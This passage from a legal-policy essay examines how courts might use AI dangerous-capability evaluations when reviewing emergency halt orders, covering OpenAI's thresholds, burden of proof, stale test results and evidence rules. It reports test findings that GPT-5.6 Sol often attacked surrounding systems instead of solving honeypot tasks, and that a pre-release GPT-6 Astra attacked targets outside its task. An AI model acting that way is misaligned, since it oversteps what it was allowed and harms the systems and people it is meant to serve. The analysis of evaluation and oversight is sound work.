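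These thresholds have some advantages as legal standards. Developers published them before any lawsuit, they cover the capabilities that officials worry about, and a company would have trouble arguing that its own definition of danger is unreasonable. But they don't match the statutes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model that could help someone kill 100 people would fall well below that level but above the FRONTIER Act's. OpenAI's conclusion that a model is below High therefore doesn't prove that it is safe under the bill's definition.

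OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, whereas the FRONTIER Act excludes help that is publicly available now. A new model could therefore reach OpenAI's High threshold because it is much more useful than a 2021 search engine, and still add nothing to what people can get from a free model in 2026. OpenAI also keeps its thresholds separate from its legal duties. In May 2026, it published another document explaining how its practices align with California's law and the EU code, and said that its own framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026).

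The wording is also open to argument. Under the framework, a model reaches High in cybersecurity by removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. In a later post, OpenAI described High models as ones that can either develop working exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. Meaningful assistance is a much lower bar than automation. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and the Critical one extremely high, and warns that AI might greatly increase what human hackers can do before it automates their work.

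OpenAI's leaders make the final decision after advice from an internal group, using what the framework calls "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. They can also change the rules. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own under certain conditions. In August 2026, the company was rewriting the framework as its models approached the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had said in the framework that it expected to update it before any model reached Critical. Even a planned rewrite is a problem for a court, which needs a standard that neither party can rewrite.

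American courts usually treat a company's internal rules as evidence of good practice, not as the legal standard. If the rules were the standard, a company with strict rules would be easier to sue than one with none.

### How GPT-6 Astra became Critical

OpenAI described Astra's capabilities in three different ways in less than four weeks. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in cybersecurity. On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra may meet the Critical threshold. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it wrote that it now believed Astra met the threshold.

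The August 7 statement was a reason for caution, not a finding that the capability existed. Suppose stricter security costs a company $50 million and prevents an expected loss of $1 billion if the model is Critical. The company should pay for it whenever the chance that the model is Critical exceeds 5%. A judge who knew only that the company had taken the precaution couldn't tell whether it thought the chance was 6% or 90%.

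Weak tests can also leave a company unable to rule out a capability it has never seen the model show. The evidence about Astra was stronger, since OpenAI based its August 7 statement on strong results and expert assessments. But OpenAI published no scores with the statement and described the evaluations as preliminary.

If courts treated a company's precautionary statements as admissions that its model is dangerous, companies would have a good reason to stop making them. The law already limits the use of repairs made after an accident as evidence of fault, for a similar reason. OpenAI said in its cyber-resilience post that it was planning "as though each new model could reach 'High' levels of cybersecurity capability". A court that took this as proof of capability would have to conclude, before any testing, that every new OpenAI model had reached High.

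The September 1 designation is much better evidence. OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

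A cross-examiner would still compare this evidence with the threshold. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given a general goal. OpenAI's post describes results on a browser and an operating system. The cross-examiner would ask whether those count as "many" critical systems and how much the experts who led the assessments helped. OpenAI may have good answers, but an official's expert who relied only on the word "Critical" couldn't give them.

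OpenAI concluded in the same post that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. The government could therefore use the post to prove capability, but OpenAI could use it to dispute the risk. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About 1 request in 12 still got past Astra's own refusals, although classifiers and account monitoring might have stopped some of those.

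The evidence on what Astra does without instructions is less consistent. OpenAI built "honeypot" tests to learn whether a model given very hard tasks would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But in AISI's simulation, a pre-release version of Astra attacked targets outside its task far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Differences in the model versions or instructions may explain the conflicting results. An expert who cited either result as evidence of real-world risk would need to explain why that test was more like real use.

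### Who should have the burden of proof

There are many gaps between a test result and a catastrophe, so the outcome may depend on which side has to prove or disprove danger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) contrasts two answers. In 2024, Luca Righetti, later a senior author of the Active Site trial, argued that a model that fails a dangerous capability test is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For instance, a model that can answer biology questions may be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti assumed that policymakers would have to prove danger. He suggested that researchers first decide what evidence would justify a step as drastic as pausing development, then design a practical test to provide it, such as a randomized trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon.

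Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil argued in 2023 that developers should have to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies in other high-risk industries do. Ideally, a developer would prove that it understands how its system reaches conclusions. Miotti and Wasil concede that nobody can do this yet, and suggest that regulators might use broader risk assessments to keep risks below a set level.

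Both positions have practical weaknesses. Scholefield and colleagues quote AISI's view that evaluations can't currently certify a system as safe. If so, a strict rule requiring developers to prove safety could halt every advanced model, including harmless ones. Righetti's approach could leave a dangerous model running while researchers spend months on a convincing trial. His claim that a model's failure on a test suggests it is safe also assumes that the testers got its best performance.

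Drug law shifts the burden of proof once a drug is on the market. Before selling a drug, the manufacturer must prove that it is safe and effective. Afterward, the government can suspend it immediately only if it finds an imminent hazard to public health, as it did with the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977. Miotti and Wasil's rule suits the decision to release a model, and Righetti's suits an emergency order against a model that people already use.

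The FRONTIER Act follows part of this pattern. The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a licensed outside assessor, to judge whether their protections are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Secretary would bear the burden of proof for an emergency order. But unlike a drug company, a developer would not need government approval before release, so nobody would have had to prove to an official that the model was safe.

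OpenAI has voluntarily moved toward proving safety in advance. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, says that the company has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risks are acceptable, and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage of development or release. A safety case could make an official's job easier. If it depended on the claim that a model can't take over a defended network, and a tester then watched the model do so, the official could show that the developer's own argument for safety had failed. She would still have to prove the imminent risk, but the developer would need a new reason to believe the model was safe.

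On November 30, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers show that their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior. To decide when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and other evaluations.

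Perplexity would be a poor basis for a legal threshold at present. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures on its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them. OpenAI's proposal also leaves open how to enforce its limits and what part governments would play.

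## How fast evaluation results go out of date

Whichever threshold a statute uses, an official will probably compare it with a test result that is weeks or months old. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and launched GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later, on November 17, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If the Secretary of Commerce had used the FRONTIER Act to halt GPT-6 Astra on the first day of its release, and the provisional and final orders had both run their full length, the halt would have ended on January 16, 2027, two months after GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

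### Four ways a result ages

A result can age because the developer changes the model, because someone gets better performance from the same model, because its safeguards change, or because the outside world changes. A recorded success and a recorded failure don't age in the same way:

| What changes | If the model passed the test | If the model failed the test |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Still true of the old version, less certain for the new one | Still true of the old version, less certain for the new one |
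| Elicitation | Unaffected | Weaker, because better tools may bring success |
| Safeguards | The capability remains, but the risk to the public may rise or fall | Weaker, if safeguards caused the failure and someone can now get past them |
| Rival models and defenses | The capability remains, but the model may add less risk | Mostly unaffected, though a stronger rival could write a better harness |

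Changes to the model are the hardest for an emergency order to deal with. The FRONTIER Act would extend an order to any model the developer makes by modifying the halted model's weights, and to later models trained "in substantial part" on its outputs, unless the order provides otherwise. Without that rule, a developer could escape an order with a day of retraining. But the rule would also extend the order to untested models, including small ones that might be unable to attack any network. The developer could ask the Secretary to lift the order for such a model, and the Secretary would have 14 days to decide. The order would not cover a successor trained from scratch without much use of the halted model's outputs, however dangerous it was.

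Better elicitation weakens only negative results, since no new harness can undo six recorded takeovers.

New safeguards don't change a finding of capability, but they can remove much of the risk to the public, as Anthropic claimed for the classifier it added to Fable 5 in June. The Secretary could plan for this by writing an order that applies only while specified safeguards are missing. After the developer installed them, the parties might still argue about whether they worked, but not about whether the original test was out of date.

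Rivals can catch up quickly. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A developer ordered to halt a model could soon argue that the order was pointless because other companies' models could do the same things. It would need results on the dangerous task itself to show this, because a general index doesn't measure performance on that task.

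The FRONTIER Act's "not publicly available" test for help with weapons favors the developer, but a separate exception for public information applies only if the information is available from "a source other than a foundation model". The government could argue from this limit that Congress meant to stop two companies with equally dangerous models from each using the other as an excuse. The developer would answer that the limit appears only in the exception, which concerns information, not assistance. The drafters should state whether the limit also applies to assistance.

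Defenses also improve. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. An attack that relies on one of those flaws will stop working on any computer where the flaw has been fixed. The model will still be able to discover such flaws, so an official should base her finding on that ability rather than on one attack.

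### How quickly the frontier moves

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, estimated that the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Others put the recent figure at about four months. If the doubling time is D, a frontier measurement of age t understates the current frontier by a factor of 2^(t/D). The table applies this to the main periods in the FRONTIER Act:

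| Age of the measurement | Four-month doubling | 89-day doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days (a provisional order) | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 90 days (a final order) | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
| 135 days (one after the other) | 2.2 times | 2.9 times |
| Six months (the longest gap between IVO reports) | 2.8 times | 4.1 times |

These factors describe how much new models improve on older ones. A model with fixed weights doesn't get 2.8 times better in six months, so an expert who multiplied its old score by 2.8 would be making a basic mistake. The claims that go out of date this quickly are comparisons, such as testimony that a model is the most capable one available or that no public model can match it.

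Researchers disagree about whether real work shows the same pace. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's trend greatly overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can handle, citing OpenAI's own agents. The length of task they complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows faster growth at lower success rates. In March, the company's agents succeeded on 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and by October they succeeded on 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. The length of task that agents could complete about a quarter of the time had therefore at least roughly doubled in seven months. These figures are OpenAI's own estimates and mostly concern harmless engineering work.

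How fast results go out of date probably also depends on the kind of task. METR found exponential growth in some capabilities in its November update but weaker results on tasks that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Developers can train models most easily on tasks that a program can check, which include many hacking tasks. Comparisons based on hacking tests may therefore go out of date sooner than those based on planning or original research.

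Public test results may already be out of date when they are published. METR studied how much AI is speeding up work at Anthropic. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The acceleration is much clearer when the data include models that Anthropic hasn't released. An official worried about a developer's internal use would need results from that developer's unreleased models.

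### When the tests themselves go out of date

METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its results that relates the chance of success to the time a task takes a human expert. On March 3, 2026, according to the update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. If time horizons double every four months, a 20% reduction equals about 39 days of progress. In a federal lawsuit, a party whose expert had used the old figures would have to correct the expert's report if the difference was material.

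Since May, METR has also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it was using. METR launched that suite in January and was already describing it as "nearly saturated" in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). A measurement above 16 hours can still support testimony that a model handles long tasks, but not a precise comparison between two models.

Adding longer tasks helps for only a limited time. Extending METR's range tenfold, to 160 hours, would allow for about 3.3 more doublings (log₂ 10), which would take 13 months at the slower pace and less than 10 at the faster one. To time a single 160-hour task, METR would need a human expert to spend four working weeks completing it. METR's November update does add much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in its title that AI capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

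When testers replace a test suite, they often can't remeasure old models. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models in January, partly because some were no longer publicly available. The new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals, which is good evidence that the method is stable. But an official who compared scores from different suites would still have to show that they are comparable, and check whether specialists still trust the tests. OpenAI, for example, stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026.

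### Expiry and renewal

A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act can end before its 45 days are up if the developer asks for a hearing. It then lapses seven days after the Secretary's decision, so the government has a week to issue a final order. The Secretary may renew a 90-day final order any number of times, but only with a new finding "based on the facts as they exist at the time of renewal".

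The bill doesn't clearly require a new test for each renewal. If the Secretary has published relevant methods, a fresh technical assessment must apply them. Otherwise, the Secretary might cite the same six successes every 90 days. Those successes would be reasonable evidence of what the model can do if its weights haven't changed, but poor evidence about its safeguards, its rivals or the defenses it would face. A judge could find a renewal arbitrary if the Secretary ignored changes in those.

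An order that suspended all internal use could prevent the necessary retesting, because the developer's staff might be unable to run the model to check a new safeguard. The bill's definition of deployment excludes giving a third party access mainly for evaluation, so an order that suspended only deployment would still let outside testers use the model. A broader order should expressly allow testing.

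IVOs would supply some of the new evidence. An IVO must report on a developer at least every six months, and within seven days of concluding that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds. If it determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. Both shorter deadlines start when the IVO reaches its conclusion, so it could spend weeks studying a bad test result without missing either. The Under Secretary could get new evidence sooner by ordering an extra assessment, which is allowed at any time.

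Seventy-two hours is usually too short to produce new evidence, though it is long enough to pass on existing evidence. METR says a time-horizon measurement takes at least one to two weeks, because staff must set up the model, complete about 1,000 runs and check suspicious ones for cheating. The hearing process allows up to 40 days, which is enough time to repeat the evaluation carefully if the testers get access immediately.

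A judge reviewing the final order would normally consider only the existing record, so a developer with a newer test should use it to ask the Secretary to rescind the order. If the Secretary refused, the developer could sue.

### Mootness

Federal courts decide only live disputes. If an order expires before the judge rules, she has nothing left to set aside, and the case usually becomes moot. The FRONTIER Act requires the district court to move as fast as possible, so it might rule within 90 days, but an appeal would probably take longer.

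The Supreme Court recognized an exception in *Southern Pacific Terminal Co. v. ICC* (1911) for disputes "capable of repetition, yet evading review". A challenger must show that the government's action was too short for the courts to review fully, and that they can reasonably expect to face the same action again. A 90-day order would easily meet the first condition, since the Court held in *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016) that two years was too short.

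It is harder to show that the action is likely to happen again, and the answer depends on what the developer is arguing. In *PETA v. Gittens* (2005), the D.C. Circuit refused to apply the exception to an animal-rights group's dispute with Washington's arts commission over a sculpture for a temporary exhibition, because the facts were so unusual. In *Del Monte Fresh Produce v. United States* (2009), the same court let an importer challenge government delays after the food had been released, because the same legal wrong was likely to recur. By that reasoning, a claim that testers misgraded two attempts would probably end when the order did, but a claim that tests on undefended networks can never justify a halt might survive, especially if the developer was about to release another model. Developers would therefore have a reason to challenge types of evidence instead of individual results.

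The rule is different if the government ends an order voluntarily. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government removed a man from the No Fly List and said it wouldn't put him back based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court allowed his case to continue because that statement didn't rule out listing him again for similar conduct. A Secretary who withdrew an order just before a ruling would have the same difficulty getting the case dismissed.

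The exception can't help a developer if Congress has barred the courts from hearing the case. The FRONTIER Act would mostly bar them from hearing challenges to a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse and never issued a final one, no judge would examine the evidence. The Secretary would need "materially different" facts to issue another provisional order against similar conduct, but a new test result might qualify.

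### Peer review and faster checks

Peer review is too slow to check a measurement of a model while the model is still current. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gave the frontier time horizon as about 50 minutes in its March 2025 version and about 110 minutes in the version accepted for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference held that December. By the time of the conference, METR had measured GPT-5 at 2 hours and 17 minutes.

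Reviewers can still assess the method, which changes more slowly than the scores. *Daubert* also doesn't require publication, and the Supreme Court acknowledged in that case that some propositions are "too particular, too new, or of too limited interest to be published". A finding about one model fits that description well. A judge could ask for a published method and then look for faster checks on how it was last used.

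Testers could register a protocol before they receive the model, fixing the number of attempts, the token budget and the treatment of cheating, which made a large difference to METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. A completely rigid protocol would cause under-elicitation, because testers have to adapt their tools to each new model. METR already uses a sensible compromise. It adjusts the harness on a small set of development tasks, then runs the model on a separate test set. A registered protocol could allow any changes until the development stage ends.

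A quick repeat of the test by another team would catch more mistakes in a particular result than review would. If each pass triples the odds of danger, as in the earlier example, a judge who initially put the probability of danger at 10% would raise it to 25% after one pass and 50% after a second, but only if the two tests were independent. A second team that reused the first team's practice network would repeat any error caused by that network's unrealistic weaknesses, so it should build its own.

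Repeating an uplift trial for every new model would take too long, but researchers might update an old trial's results by comparing the models it tested with a newer one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 on the same programming task. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. A similar comparison on harmless laboratory tasks could show how much a new model improves on those in the Active Site trial. The pilot's result wouldn't apply to biology, and METR describes its research notes as unpolished and less thoroughly reviewed than its main research.

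Retesting before each renewal would be easiest if the original order specified what to test. The FRONTIER Act requires every order to state the criteria for lifting it and to describe any corrective action that would remove the risk. The Secretary could use those criteria to require an independent test of the new safeguards, with a set number of attempts and a maximum success rate. The developer would then know what evidence it needed, and a judge could check whether the Secretary had followed the order's terms.

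## Who could testify, and what they could disclose

An independent test won't help an official or a judge much unless someone can explain it and answer questions about it. How much a witness matters depends on the procedure. At a hearing under the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill on emergency orders, the Secretary of Commerce could probably rely on a written report, as the government relied on doctors' written reports in *Perales*. At a trial under Anthropic's draft bill, Commerce would need either a witness or a rule that admits the report without a witness.

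### The possible witnesses

The people who know a model best are usually the least independent or the least free to talk about it:

| Witness | Knowledge of the model | Independence | Freedom to speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | Greatest, including unreleased versions and customer records | Low | Confidentiality agreements, which a court can override |
| CAISI | Its own tests, possibly with classified questions | Independent of developers, but part of the Commerce Department | Commerce decides whether its staff may give expert testimony |
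| UK AISI | Its own tests, sometimes on unreleased versions | High, though it needs developers' cooperation | Largely beyond the reach of an American subpoena |
| METR and similar groups | Its own tests and whatever the developer shows it | Fairly high, but dependent on access | Subject to any terms it accepted in return for access |
| Academics | Usually only the public version | Often high, depending on funding | Free to discuss their own work |
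| IVOs | Unredacted records, systems and staff | Licensed as independent, but hired by the developer | Subject to the developer's confidentiality terms |

In a lawsuit, the government could use Rule 30(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure to make a developer choose someone to answer questions under oath on the company's behalf. That person would have to learn what the company knows about the topics of questioning, so not having run a test themselves would not excuse them from answering questions about it.

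The developer has more control over outside teams that it hires for the lawsuit. The other side can usually find out what a hired expert learned only if that expert is going to testify. A developer could therefore have five teams test its model on a practice network and call only the team with the most favorable result to testify. If the model takes over the network in 20% of attempts, a team that makes ten attempts has about an 11% chance of seeing no takeovers (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). If five teams each make ten attempts, the chance that at least one sees no takeovers is about 43%. A judge could make this kind of selection harder by ordering both sides to register their tests before running them.

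Academics and METR's staff might not want to testify for either side. If neither side has hired an expert, Rule 45 lets a judge cancel a subpoena that would force her to give opinions from her own research. The protection is weaker if her work describes the specific events in dispute, so METR might have to explain its measurement of the halted model but not its general views on AI risk. The rule also limits how far a witness must travel, so a judge in Washington generally couldn't make a researcher in California attend the trial. The lawyers would have to record her testimony near her home and play it in court.

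### Government evaluators

In *United States ex rel. Touhy v. Ragen* (1951), the Supreme Court held that a court could not punish an FBI agent for withholding records when the Attorney General's rules forbade him to release them. Many agencies now have "*Touhy* rules", which require employees to get permission before testifying about their work. When the United States is a party to a case, the Commerce Department's rules bar its employees from appearing as expert witnesses for any other party. A federal ethics rule similarly restricts employees throughout the executive branch, unless their agency authorizes the testimony.

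These rules would have hurt Anthropic if it had challenged the June 2026 order in court. The company says CAISI's testers thought highly of Fable 5's safeguards, and it would have wanted one of them to testify to that. But the testers work for the department that issued the order.

When the government is a party, a judge can still order it to produce documents and fact witnesses. A CAISI tester might then have to describe what she did and what happened, even if she couldn't give the developer an opinion on what the results meant. Congress could help by letting either side call CAISI's testers as experts. Otherwise, the Secretary could use CAISI's opinion when it supported an order and keep it out of court when it didn't.

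UK AISI has no stake in a dispute between an American developer and the Commerce Department. But an American court usually can't compel testimony from people in Britain who aren't U.S. citizens or residents. The court would have to ask the British authorities for help, which could take longer than a 90-day order lasts. AISI could volunteer a witness by video, but it might hesitate to help one side in an American lawsuit because it needs governments and developers to cooperate with it later.

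### Payment, access and certification

Payment rarely disqualifies an expert. Each side normally pays its own experts, and Rule 26 requires a hired expert's report to disclose her fee and every case in which she has testified in the previous four years. Professional ethics rules generally prohibit paying her more if her side wins.

The FRONTIER Act would apply the same principle to the auditors who check each year whether a large developer is following its own safety framework. A developer could pay its auditor, but the amount could not depend on the results. Neither could have a financial interest in the other.

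METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Lawyers cross-examining its staff would probably do better to ask about its need for access than about money. METR also has an embedded role at Anthropic. An embedded evaluator can learn things that no outside academic could, such as how an unreleased model behaves in daily use. But if Anthropic's lawyers presented her as a neutral witness, the government's lawyers would ask who can end the arrangement and whether the company reviews what she publishes. The same arrangement would make her more credible if she testified against Anthropic, because she would be risking her access.

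IVOs would have more formal guarantees of independence. To get a license, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its testing methods and its staff's technical qualifications for approval. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes before the government saw it. The lead assessor would sign the report and certify that it is accurate, that the assessors are qualified and that there are no conflicts of interest.

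A certificate gives the lawyers a named person to question, though it doesn't prove that its conclusion is right. Any false statement in it could badly damage her credibility. But she may not have run the test herself, because an IVO may hire specialists for parts of an assessment. If the dispute is about whether the model took control of the network in six attempts, the lawyers would need to question the specialist who read the logs.

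An IVO's license could also influence its testimony. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if models the IVO had verified lacked acceptable protections, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. An IVO that testified for a model it had verified would therefore be defending its license as well as its opinion. The rule might also lead IVOs to report every small weakness as a precaution, and a judge would have to work out which ones they considered serious.

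### How a report gets in without its author

Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial or hearing and offered to prove that it is true. Courts usually exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the person who made the statement. A test report is hearsay if the government uses it to prove that a model took over a network, but a court could still admit it under several rules.

A system card is the easiest document for the government to use. Under Rule 801(d)(2), a party's own statement is not hearsay when the opposing party offers it. Judges generally don't require such a statement to come from someone with first-hand knowledge or to meet the rules on opinions. OpenAI could therefore have trouble excluding its own published statement that GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

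The rule doesn't let a developer offer its own card to prove that its model is safe. But if the government quotes one part of the card, Rule 106 lets the developer introduce any other part that the judge should in fairness consider at the same time. Since December 2023, it can do so even over a hearsay objection. The developer could probably introduce a passage explaining that the testers had turned off the safeguards, but it could not use the rule to introduce a chapter on the model's good behavior.

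Outside testers' findings in a system card are harder to attribute to the developer. If a card merely reports that AISI found a dangerous capability, the developer could argue that this is AISI's statement, not its own. The government would then have to show that the developer had adopted the finding, for example by relying on it to set the model's risk level.

Rule 803(8) covers public records, including factual findings from a legally authorized investigation. In *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988), the families of two Navy pilots blamed a crash on a fault in the pilots' training plane, while a Navy investigator had concluded that pilot error was the most likely cause. The Supreme Court held that "factual findings" can include conclusions and opinions, so the manufacturer could use the report. CAISI's reports could also qualify, and some American courts have applied the rule to foreign governments'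 records, which would help get AISI's reports admitted.

The other side can keep a public report out by showing that it isn't trustworthy. Judges consider how soon the investigator acted, how skilled he was and whether he had a motive to reach a particular result. A report that CAISI wrote before anyone considered an order would be harder to challenge on these grounds than one it wrote after the Secretary had announced the order.

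METR and IVOs are not public offices, so their records would need to meet Rule 803(6), which covers records an organization keeps as part of its regular activities. Someone who knew about the events must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at about the time they happened. A written certificate can establish this without a live witness. METR's notes on each attempt fit the rule well, but a report it wrote specifically for a lawsuit would not.

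The last route is through another expert. Rule 703 lets an expert rely on otherwise inadmissible information if experts in her field reasonably rely on that kind of information. A penetration tester could use AISI's results in forming an opinion about hospital networks. She would need to apply her own knowledge to them, because an expert who only repeats someone else's conclusion has the same problem Stuart Russell had with the extinction estimates in Musk's case.

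Criminal trials are stricter about what experts can rely on. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reports that many lower courts read *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) as preventing a prosecution expert from relying on certain forensic reports by people who don't testify. That decision rests on a criminal defendant's right to confront witnesses, so it wouldn't affect a civil dispute over an emergency order. It could matter if the government prosecuted someone for misusing a model and wanted to prove what the model could do.

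### Secret tests and *Biestek*

A witness may be willing to testify but refuse to disclose the test tasks. Published tasks may end up in training data, and tasks about weapons can be dangerous to publish. An evaluation company may also sell access to its questions, and government tasks may be classified.

In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), the Supreme Court considered a case in which an agency's expert withheld her data. Michael Biestek, a former construction worker, had applied for disability benefits. A vocational expert testified that the economy had 240,000 bench assembler jobs and 120,000 sorter jobs that someone with his limitations could do. She said her figures came partly from her own surveys of employers. When Biestek's lawyer asked to see the surveys, the expert said they were in confidential client files. The lawyer suggested that she provide them with the clients' names removed,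 but the agency's judge refused to require it.

The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Biestek, who had asked for a rule that an expert's testimony can never be substantial evidence if she refuses a request for the data behind it. The majority held that courts must decide case by case. An expert with strong credentials, a well-accepted method and a good reason for secrecy may provide substantial evidence without disclosing her data. A refusal may count against an expert, particularly if she has no good reason for it or her testimony has other weaknesses. Justice Neil Gorsuch objected in dissent that the agency's expert had claimed to have the best evidence and then withheld it.

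A government tester could rely on *Biestek* if she declined to reveal questions about making a pathogen, and her reason would be stronger than client confidentiality. But she would have more trouble with the other conditions, because tests of AI agents don't yet have a well-accepted method for predicting real attacks. The developer's lawyer should question her closely about how she chose the tasks, how many attempts she made and who checked the grading. The *Biestek* majority noted that cross-examination can expose weak testimony even when the data stay private.

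The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to hand over all the information behind the order, which gives the developer an argument that Biestek didn't have. In a federal trial, Rule 26 would also require the government's hired expert to disclose the facts and data she considered. *Biestek* would help the government most under the AI Kill Switch Act, which does not require the government to show the company the evidence.

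### The TrueAllele disputes

Criminal defendants have had little success getting access to secret forensic software. TrueAllele, the DNA program discussed earlier, calculates how strongly a mixed sample points to a particular person. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) surveys 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed access to TrueAllele's source code. Courts declined to compel disclosure in 21 of them.

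In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court reasoned that the defense already understood TrueAllele's method from patents and published articles. The court also relied on validation studies and testimony that came largely from the program's developer, Mark Perlin, who had a financial interest in it. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court granted the defense access. It found it circular to use Perlin's own studies to prevent an independent examination that might show he was wrong.

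The defense in *Pickett* also had an example of what a published method can leave out. Another court had ordered the release of the code for FST, a DNA program based on the same general method. An audit found that FST ignored some weakly informative parts of the DNA. The documentation didn't reveal this choice, and experts later showed that it could overstate the likelihood of guilt. AI evaluations have similar problems. The curve-fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 was in how it carried out the calculation, so someone who had read only a general description of the method could easily have missed it.

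A developer fighting an emergency order should do better than most of the TrueAllele defendants. Perlin's company wasn't a party to their cases, and Cen and colleagues note that courts are more reluctant to make non-parties disclose information. Here the government would be a party and would often control the test. A developer also has the money and staff to examine the code, which few criminal defendants have.

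But the government could be in the defendants' position when it needs something from the developer. Cen and colleagues call this the "privatization of proof". A company that controls a system can demand a good reason for access while holding the information the other side needs to give one. An official who suspects that a model has a dangerous capability may need to test an unreleased version to show it, and the developer may refuse access because she hasn't shown it.

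Cen and colleagues propose that courts ask whether a different kind of access would serve the same purpose. The right to send a model many queries, together with user logs and enough computing power, may sometimes replace a copy of its weights. For the network test, the government might need only access to the exact version of the model, a way to run it without safeguards and a large token budget. It could then answer most of its questions without creating another copy of the weights that could be stolen.

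### Protective orders, private review and neutral experts

A protective order lets the other side see secret material on conditions that a judge sets. The order might allow only outside lawyers and named experts to see the test tasks, on a computer with no internet connection, and forbid them to show the tasks to the developer's training staff. The court in *Pickett* used a protective order for TrueAllele's code. Such an order is usually the best remedy for proprietary tests, because an expert on the other side can still look for mistakes.

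It works less well for tasks that reveal dangerous knowledge. Each additional expert who learns how to overcome an obstacle in making a pathogen could leak that knowledge. The judge could limit access to people who already have it, such as a virologist with experience of secure government work. The developer might find it hard to recruit such an expert who hasn't also worked for the agency that wrote the test.

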